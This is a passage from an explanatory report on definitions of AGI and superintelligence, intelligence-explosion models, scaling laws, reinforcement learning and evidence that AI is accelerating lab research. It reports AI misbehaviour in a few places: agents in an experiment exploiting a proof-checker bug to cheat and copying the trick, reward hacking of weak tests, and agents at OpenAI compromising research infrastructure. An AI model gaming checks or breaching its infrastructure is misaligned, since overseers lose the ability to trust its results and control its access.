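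The audit is the most useful part. OpenAI wrote a definition of AGI that its own products may one day meet, and Huang announced that AGI had arrived, running on hardware that Nvidia sells. Neither fact makes a claim false, but a government would want both on record before basing a rule on the company's word.

The verdicts are already out of date, since they rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. For example, the best ARC-AGI-2 competition score the paper cites is from 2025, and the 2026 winner far surpassed it. The argument that today's systems learn too inefficiently to count as AGI is now much weaker. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and acknowledges that other people need to apply the framework before it counts as validated.

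A larger limitation is that DAF-AGI can show that a definition is vague or self-serving but cannot settle whether AGI should mean earning power, learning speed or a wide range of skills. Aguilera Briones accepts this and argues that more evidence about AI systems will not end the dispute by itself, because the definitions measure different things. Some terms of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to Huxiu, the companies have since replaced that condition with a fixed period.

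## What would make a system superintelligent, and how it might arise

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in what they compare the machine with. Good compared it with the cleverest person. The top level of the *Levels of AGI* grid requires a system to outperform every individual, by any margin. Nick Bostrom described several ways a machine could surpass people but didn't say by how much. A later proposal from Google DeepMind compares the machine with an entire field of research.

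### Three forms and one threshold

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes:

- **Speed superintelligence** can do what a person can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds working together. It improves when it gains members or organizes them better.
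- **Quality superintelligence** can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that no other animal can.

The forms suit different tasks. Someone working ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching separately would be only a little faster than one. Ten people checking a thousand contracts, however, can divide them up. Bostrom thought that each form could eventually build the other two, so they differ more in what they can do directly than in what they could eventually achieve.

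"Much faster" could mean ten times or a million times faster. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues set a rough threshold. On virtually all tasks, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology and knowledge. It should take perhaps a tenth of that time or less.

The date is there because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard of "better than people" keeps rising. At the extreme, people could solve any problem by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer, which people in 2010 could not have done within ten years.

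Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 person-years of work. A single mind at their level would have to think 200,000 times as fast as a person to match that in one year, or 20,000 copies of it could each run at ten times human speed. A superintelligence in this sense may consist of millions of copies, so the threshold allows either approach. It also allows a better mind that needs less thinking to do the same work. The threshold isn't a practical test, because nobody will hire 20,000 experts for a decade to make the comparison. Genewein and colleagues accept this, and warn that people might not recognize a superintelligence if they gave it only mundane tasks.

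AlphaFold may well predict protein structures better than a large team using 2010 technology. It still isn't superintelligent, and better predictions would not make it so, because the definition covers virtually everything people do and AlphaFold cannot draft a contract or plan a research programme.

### Why the categories can overlap

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because current models already are and mainly lack generality.

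A system with a jagged profile becomes an AGI when enough of its weaker abilities reach the human median, and by then its strongest abilities may be far above it. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did far better on expert-level mathematics than on business workflows. A successor that matched an ordinary office worker in its weak areas would be both a median-level AGI and better at solving mathematical problems than most mathematicians.

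Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence need not arrive as separate stages. Many of a superintelligence's abilities may exist before general AI does, and the remaining gap could close quickly, or very slowly if the last weaknesses are the hardest to fix.

### What digital systems gain from more computing power

Digital systems have several advantages over brains that grow as computers improve. Genewein and colleagues list six:

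- **Input and output.** A language model can already take in several books in seconds.
- **Thinking speed.** Faster chips shorten each step of a computation, and more chips let more steps run at once.
- **Memory.** A system can hold far more in working memory than a person can, and today's models have already memorized large parts of the internet.
- **Changing hardware.** The same program can move to a faster or more efficient computer.
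- **Copying.** Engineers can duplicate a system along with everything it has learned, and pause or restart the copies as needed.
- **Shared experience.** Copies can exchange complete records of what they did, and identical ones can even pool the changes to their weights.

Bostrom estimated that electronic components work about ten million times as fast as neurons. That doesn't make a machine think ten million times as fast, because it may need a vast number of operations for something a brain does in one step. Sharing experience has limits too, since a record of someone else's decisions can lack the information needed to learn how to decide well. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence suggests that slow communication even helps people, because it forces them to condense their experience into concepts. A machine with a fast connection might never have to do this.

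To estimate how quickly these advantages might grow, Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates. Computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years.

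Spending can hardly grow at that rate for long. Even without that growth, they expect the cost of a fixed AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Today's abilities would then be available to almost anyone, even if the best models had stopped improving.

### Four routes from general AI to superintelligence

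Genewein and colleagues describe four routes, which developers can follow at the same time and which could reinforce each other.

**Scaling** means training larger models on more data and letting them think for longer. High-quality text may run out later this decade, and money, energy or chips could also run short. Developers can partly replace text with simulations, or let a model work at length on a problem and train its successor on the best answers. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go in a similar way, by learning from its own games. But careless training on a model's own output can make the next model worse. More computation doesn't always produce more intelligence, either. Even chess has far too many lines of play to try them all, so the strongest programs depend on judging well which moves to ignore.

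**A new paradigm** might replace the current method of training a large network on human data. It could need much less data or energy, but nobody can forecast its discovery. New ideas may become harder to find. A new method may also prove useful only at a large scale, which few will pay for while chips and software suit the current method.

A new paradigm may be necessary if the "abstraction barrier" hypothesis, proposed by Genewein's co-author Alexander Lerchner, is right. It holds that models trained on human concepts can recombine them but cannot form new ones from raw observation. For example, a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton, seems very unlikely to work out general relativity, since it wouldn't even have calculus.

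A recent result in mathematics is partial evidence against this. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". So a model can produce mathematical objects that had not occurred to the experts. But the model started with concepts that mathematicians had already defined, which is different from deriving an idea such as force from observations of moving objects.

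**Collectives** of AGIs might be superhuman even if no member was, just as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. An AI organization could grow within hours by starting more copies. Its chief executive could talk to every employee directly, which would remove many layers of management. But larger groups need more coordination, and human groups benefit from having members who know different things. Copies of one model may share the same blind spots, and it is unclear how far giving them different instructions can make up for that.

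Bad behavior can also spread through a group of AI agents. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

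**Recursive improvement** is the modern form of Good's intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces still better systems. AI systems can contribute by writing better code and designing better chips, by producing training data for the next generation, or by dividing work more efficiently and using the savings for further growth.

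The loop needs computing power for experiments and a reliable measure of progress. The conference experiment shows why the measure matters, because a system under strong pressure to raise a score may get better at exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of becoming more capable. Tests that compare machines with people also become uninformative once machines are far ahead, and nobody has yet designed a practical test of general intelligence above the human level.

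Governments or companies could deliberately slow progress on any of the four routes, for example after a serious accident, but competition between companies and between states makes this harder.

### How fast recursive improvement could go

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how much each improvement accelerates the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists often use:

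dA/dt = k × Aʳ

Here A is some measure of capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant. The exponent r sets the strength of the feedback. When A doubles, progress becomes 2ʳ times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase in A. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and every doubling takes the same amount of time.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how many months each later one takes for three values of r.

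| Doubling | Diminishing returns (r = 0.5) | Exponential growth (r = 1) | Hyperbolic growth (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 6 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Time for all of the first ten (about 1,000-fold) | 75 years | 10 years | just under 2 years |

The first doubling takes the same time in all three columns, so early data may not be enough to tell which kind of growth is under way. In the last column, the doubling times (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on) never add up to more than 24 months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Mathematicians call the point where growth becomes infinite a singularity, and any r above 1 leads to one.

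Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Something would stop the process first, but a hyperbola could still describe a large rise in capability before it ceased to fit. In the example, the tenth doubling takes about 17 hours and the twentieth about a minute, which is absurd if each doubling requires building and testing a new system. Ord shows that, however large the improvements are, growth cannot reach a singularity unless the generation time (the time it takes to go once round the loop) shrinks towards zero. He thinks faster-than-exponential growth would probably end once developers could not shorten the loop any further. He also points out that some growth, such as dA/dt = A × log A, is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity.

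The same framework can include the fact that good ideas become harder to find. In a standard model of research,

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers, and δ is their basic productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential.

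Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and let A measure how efficiently they use computers. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same hardware can run. If C is the amount of hardware, L = C × A, and substituting this into the equation gives A the exponent

r = 1 + λ − β

Growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If β is 0.8 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes longer. Ord notes that the model describes a growing number of equally clever researchers, so it leaves out any gains from making them cleverer. It also leaves out experiments, which could slow the process down.

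### The case against sustained hyperbolic growth

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but rejects the claim that their intelligence will then grow explosively through many orders of magnitude. In Bostrom's model, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, not just a few plausible considerations.

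Rapid growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Research also tends to become less productive over time. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Chip makers kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 only by greatly increasing their research effort, because research productivity fell 18-fold. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same decline, since it comes from the problems rather than from who works on them.

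A single bottleneck can limit how much a whole process speeds up. If nine-tenths of the process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole is only ten times as fast. Building chip factories and power stations, for example, could be such a bottleneck because it takes time.

Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has generally brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess ratings and weather forecasts. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

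The objection about linear gains depends on the scale used. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The lack of an agreed unit is also a problem for believers in an intelligence explosion, because "a thousand times as intelligent" has no clear meaning.

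Falling research productivity doesn't rule out hyperbolic growth. As Thorstad acknowledges, models of an intelligence explosion often include it, and the outcome depends on whether the AI workforce grows fast enough to make up for it. Chip makers needed decades to increase their research effort 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year.

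The autumn's results in mathematics show what automated research can do in a mature field. According to Aaronson, OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 long-standing open problems, and it solved roughly a tenth of them, using an average of about three hours of computation per problem. But AI researchers, unlike mathematicians, have to wait for experiments. The strongest objection is therefore that experiments would be a bottleneck, which more or faster researchers would not fully remove.

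Some defenders of the singularity hypothesis hold a weaker version of it. The paper announced in *rebooting the singularity* describes the singularity as a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This version doesn't require growth through many orders of magnitude, so much of Thorstad's argument doesn't apply to it.

Superintelligence does not depend on an explosion either. Suppose a company could run 2,000 AI systems as good as human experts, at human speed. If their number grew tenfold a year, which is exponential growth, the company could run 200,000 two years later. In one year they could do as much work as DeepMind's hypothetical experts do in ten. Whether they could cooperate as well as the experts is the open question about collectives, but no step requires hyperbolic growth. Thorstad argues well against confident predictions of an explosion,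 but his case is much weaker against superintelligence arriving over a decade or two.

### Limits on any superintelligence

A superintelligence would not be all-knowing or all-powerful, however it arose. No signal can travel faster than light, and erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. Some mathematical statements are impossible to prove or disprove within a given system of axioms, and no program can predict for every other program whether it will stop. Measurements have finite precision, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. These limits are firm, but most are too far removed from practical problems to show whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

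Computational complexity may limit a superintelligence sooner. It describes how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many important problems, a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find one. Most computer scientists believe that no quick way exists for the hardest of these, the "NP-hard" problems. If this unproved conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, is true, even a superintelligence could not solve every large case of these problems quickly.

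A supposed limit can also turn out to be wrong. In a puzzle called 3SAT, one looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions. The exponential time hypothesis held that the number of steps needed must grow exponentially with the number of values, *n*. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it, and researchers began to organize an independent review. Aaronson gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly exp(n/√log n). For 1,000 values, ignoring constants, the number of steps still has more than 160 digits. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose the hypothesis, expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

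A problem that is hard to solve exactly may still have good approximate solutions. Programs play superb chess, though no computer will play provably perfect chess because there are far too many possible games. Genewein and colleagues therefore think that the informative limits would be proofs that a problem doesn't even allow a good approximation. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, then for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard. Assuming P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm could then do better in the worst case, but a superintelligence might still do well on the cases that come up in practice.

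The most practical limit is probably time. Chemical reactions, the growth of organisms and economic changes all take time, and nobody can simulate them precisely enough to do without experiments. If a ten-year project consists of four years of thinking and six of waiting for results, infinitely fast thinking shortens it only to six years. A better scientist might need fewer experiments or run more of them at once, but could not learn in a month what a treatment does to people after five years. DeepMind's threshold requires a superintelligence to finish in about a year what takes the experts ten, which no system could do for a problem that depends on watching people age. That part of the definition makes sense only for tasks where most of the time goes into thinking.

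## The leading labs' route: scaling, reinforcement learning and automated AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are following roughly the same route towards general AI. They train large models on more data, train them further with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and let them compute for longer before answering. They then use the resulting systems to speed up research on the next ones. These methods have produced most of the recent progress, but the labs can't use them to predict which abilities a new model will have.

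### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to the resources that went into training it. The error here is the average −log *p* penalty from next-token prediction. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

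L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the error, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Using ten times as many weights cuts the second term by 54%, and using ten times as much data cuts the third by 48%. Enlarging only the model doesn't reduce the data term, so developers increase both model size and data.

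Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so each row takes 100 times as much as the one above. The last column gives the perplexity, e^L, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between.

| Weights | Training tokens | Error (L) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 13.2 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 8.4 |
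| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 | 6.8 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.80 | 6.1 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation lowers the error by about half as much as the previous one. The last two rows are extrapolations, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula only to models with up to about 16 billion weights. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but note that simple ones sometimes break down.

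The formula does not predict particular abilities, partly because L is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, and learning the skill cuts the penalty on those tokens from 4.6 to 0.1. The average falls by 0.00045, which would be very hard to notice.

A smooth improvement can also look like a sudden new ability. If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. The scaling law gives neither the success rate per step nor the number of steps.

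Researchers can instead combine many benchmarks into a single index and extrapolate that, which Genewein and colleagues consider sound. But an index can rise while some abilities stand still, and it covers only abilities that someone has written a test for. In the autumn of 2026, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published the history of its models' pretraining perplexity, a measure closer to the original formula, and suggested using perplexity to pace AI development.

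### How fast effective compute is growing

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The first two give 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computation that developers used for their largest training runs over the past decade.

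The factor of 3 means developers need a third as much computation as a year earlier to reach the same result. It raises the total growth in effective compute to 11.25-fold a year, or 100-fold in about 1.9 years. If all of that growth went into single training runs, each step down the table would take that long.

The estimate is very uncertain. Some recent measurements put the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year, which would raise total growth to 22.5-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, the total would be 9-fold a year with that gain (1.5 × 6) and 4.5-fold with the original threefold gain (1.5 × 3). Over five years, growth of 4.5-fold a year compounds to about 1,800-fold, and growth of 22.5-fold a year to almost 6 million-fold.

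Another problem is that the algorithmic factor measures efficiency only on tasks that AI systems can already do. Researchers calculate it from how much less computation a newer method needs to match an old result, such as the accuracy of a 2012 image classifier. A threefold reduction in the computation needed for an old task does not necessarily make a new task possible. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether new abilities will grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between as effective compute grows exponentially.

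### Learning from answers that a program can check

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards instead favours attempts that reach a correct result. In methods such as GRPO, the model writes several attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The program might compare the answer with a known number, run tests on code or check a mathematical proof. Developers add harder problems as the model improves.

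The difficulty of the problems matters because a method that compares attempts with each other learns nothing when they all get the same score. With eight independent attempts and a success rate of *q*, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is

1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸

This is 99% when *q* is 0.5 and 57% when it is 0.1, but only 8% when it is 0.01. A model therefore learns very little from problems far beyond its current ability, and has to work up to them through easier ones.

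If the checker examines only the result, the model can find methods that no person has written down, but it can also cheat. For example, if the tests for a sorting program cover only three lists, a program that stores the sorted versions of those lists passes every test. Developers can add hidden tests or inspect the model's reasoning, but they have to anticipate the trick or catch it afterwards.

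### Computing for longer before answering

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by giving it more computation for each question. One way is to let it write a long chain of reasoning, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Another is to run many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

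1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has probability *q* = 0.1 of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, and fifty give 99.5%. But someone or something still has to pick out the right answer, and a program can do this for a proof or for code with good tests.

Without a checker, the software might choose the most common answer, which helps only if the model's mistakes are scattered across different answers. If the right answer appears in 10% of attempts and one wrong answer in 40%, more attempts make this vote more likely to choose the wrong answer. Voting also makes little sense for an essay, since no two attempts will be the same.

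The two methods reinforce each other. By reasoning for longer, a model can solve problems that it usually gets wrong, and developers can train the next model on the successful attempts.

### Why mathematics and code benefit most

Much of mathematics and programming is easy to check reliably. Lean, for example, is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can verify every step. When Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, the Lean proof ran to 17.4 million lines, far more than anyone could read with care. *AI #196* reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000 lines. Shortening a proof is also well suited to these methods, because the computer can check every shorter version.

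Code often comes with a standard to check it against, too. Genewein and colleagues mention the translation of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Translators can check their work by running the old and new versions on the same inputs and comparing what they do.

There is no such check for whether a history lesson is interesting or a business plan is wise. Developers can have people grade the results, but this is slow, and the graders may disagree. A second model can grade faster, but training then rewards whatever that model scores highly, even when the score is wrong. Some work gives clear feedback only much later. A manager may not find out for two years whether a hiring decision was good, and even then luck may have played a part.

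*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Ethan Mollick's trials of Claude Fable 5.2 fit this description. The model wrote working games for an unfamiliar device on the first attempt, but its literature course was joyless and it never cut anything from its research paper.

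The gap is real but hard to measure, because without a reliable checker it is difficult to test systems as well as train them. The boundary isn't fixed, since developers can train for each part of a task that they learn to check. For example, a program can't judge a whole market report, but it can check whether the sources exist and the sums are right. The rest is mostly judgement about what is worth doing, and it isn't clear how much of that developers can break down into parts a program can check.

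### OpenAI's intern and researcher

Programs can check only some of the work in AI research. They can test whether new code runs faster or a new training method lowers a model's error, but they can't determine which research question justifies six months and a thousand chips. OpenAI's two targets roughly follow this division.

Sam Altman announced two targets for OpenAI in October 2025. He thought it plausible that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first target. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take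 a skilled researcher a few days. The AI researcher planned for 2028 would also choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI published several measurements in support:

- By mid-August, its agents worked for a combined 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. Until June, they had worked less than the people did.
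- The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 worth of computation a day at OpenAI's public prices. At the 90th percentile, the figure was over $7,000.
- Each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI also had much more computing power by then.
- Agents succeeded more often at tasks of several lengths between January and July. Even so, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

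These figures fit the definition of an intern, which allows for human direction. But hours of agent work measure effort, not results, and OpenAI measured them itself. The strongest evidence that the second target is still some way off is how researchers use the agents. OpenAI sorted that use into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in all six, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

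By December, OpenAI had not announced reaching the second target, which was still 15 months away. In November it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement ability, according to therandomarchivist's *2027*. The same blog post quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill".

### How much AI is speeding up research

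More code does not mean proportionally more research. In July, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked out what an eightfold rise in code output at Anthropic might imply. In one standard economic model, a researcher's output depends on code and other work as follows:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β was one half and other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This estimate assumes that each line is as useful as before, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs for the same job. It also leaves out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas.

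People's impressions of how much AI speeds up their work are less reliable than measurements. METR (2026) found in an early-2025 trial that software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, developers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, but the plausible range was from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the later trial may have missed the developers and tasks that benefited most.

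The most direct evidence on a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate relies partly on an index of many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

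METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, mostly by assisting people rather than working alone, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Employees using the newest internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the polls were informal and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

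The acceleration is easier to see with Anthropic's unreleased models, which make it much less likely that progress made a single jump in 2026 and otherwise kept its old pace. As thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out, one can still argue for that view from the public models alone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

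Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up its research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. A company could double its pace on these tasks while improving much more slowly at everything else.

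### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within that year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast two milestones:

- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** A company would rather rely entirely on its AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. All the authors think this will probably happen in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much.
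- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI systems can automate all white-collar work. The authors give this a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028.

Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the authors, had given only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) before 2029. Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027. Their main evidence is METR's estimate. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (one way to get this figure is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

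Because METR's estimate is uncertain, this result is too. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the total acceleration is 1.3 and 2.4 if it is 3, and the 80% figure is a guess. A much slower forecast would therefore also be consistent with the report.

The group's forecasting record is inconclusive. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they revised that figure to about 75% in July. Progress can be behind the scenario on those measures and ahead on research acceleration, because they are different quantities, but the new forecasts then depend heavily on the acceleration continuing to grow.

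### Objections about extrapolation and bottlenecks

Small differences in a growth rate can move such forecasts by years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a method that takes the factor by which AI speeds up coding, subtracts 1, and assumes that the result doubles at regular intervals. If AI makes coding twice as fast, the result is 1, and three doublings raise it to 8, which is a ninefold speed-up. That takes one year if the result doubles every four months and two years if it doubles every eight, and a few noisy measurements can't reliably distinguish between those doubling times. Lifland et al. prefer this method to extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete, partly because nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation of coding.

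Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that both the forecasts and the benchmarks behind them overestimate what AI can do in real work. Benchmark designers choose tasks that a program can score, which leaves out much of the messiness of real jobs. In data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI completes much shorter tasks than the charts imply. From June to October, the length of tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle internally at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had predicted.

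This is good evidence that benchmark results should not be taken to describe ordinary work. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because four months is a short period and researchers give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which can hold down the measured success rate. Naam also had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company whose acceleration METR studied.

Bottlenecks could also slow the feedback. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects computing power to become scarcer relative to ideas. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times and was not confident. Redactions prevent outsiders from seeing how it reached that conclusion. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety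 community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) thought the report was "missing too much".

Companies may also slow down on purpose, which the forecasts exclude. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. In August, new security rules cut the computing power going to its most advanced class of model by a further 59% in a week. Researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models.

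Even people who expect very fast progress disagree about 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR that year a little below 50%. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They expect human and organisational change to determine how quickly AI has its effects.

A 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, according to Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. The survey predates most of the progress discussed here, so it is a poor guide to what researchers expect now. But the 69-year gap between two questions that sound similar still shows that wording can greatly affect the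 answers. Sarma and colleagues also found that experts with the same definitions and data still reach very different conclusions.

### How far this is an agenda for general AI

The labs' route has more elements of a research agenda than most of its critics acknowledge. It specifies its inputs (computing power, data and better algorithms) and gets feedback from prediction error, automatic checkers and benchmarks. OpenAI has even set a date for its automated researcher. A company can plan budgets and experiments around these elements, and the results in mathematics show how much this approach can achieve.

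But none of the labs' methods divides general AI into a set of abilities and explains how to achieve each one. The scaling law has terms for model size and data, but none for judgement or the ability to retain what a system learns while in use. Training with checkable rewards improves the abilities developers know how to score, and the evidence on how well these gains carry over to other tasks is mixed. The labs mostly find out what a new model can do by training and then testing it.

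The usual answer is that automated researchers will work out the rest. This is the step from SAR to TED-AI, and it is the least certain part of the plan. An SAR needs to be superhuman only at AI research, so it could still be narrow AI. If it ran a thousand experiments on how to train good business judgement, it would need some way to tell which had worked, and that same measurement problem holds back human researchers today. It might solve the problem, perhaps by inventing better tests or finding a way of training whose benefits spread much more widely, but nobody has shown that it would.

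OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and AI research is only one occupation. Reaching the March 2028 target would therefore be a very large achievement but would still leave most of that definition unmet.

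## Other routes: world models, learning from experience, program search and cognitive architectures

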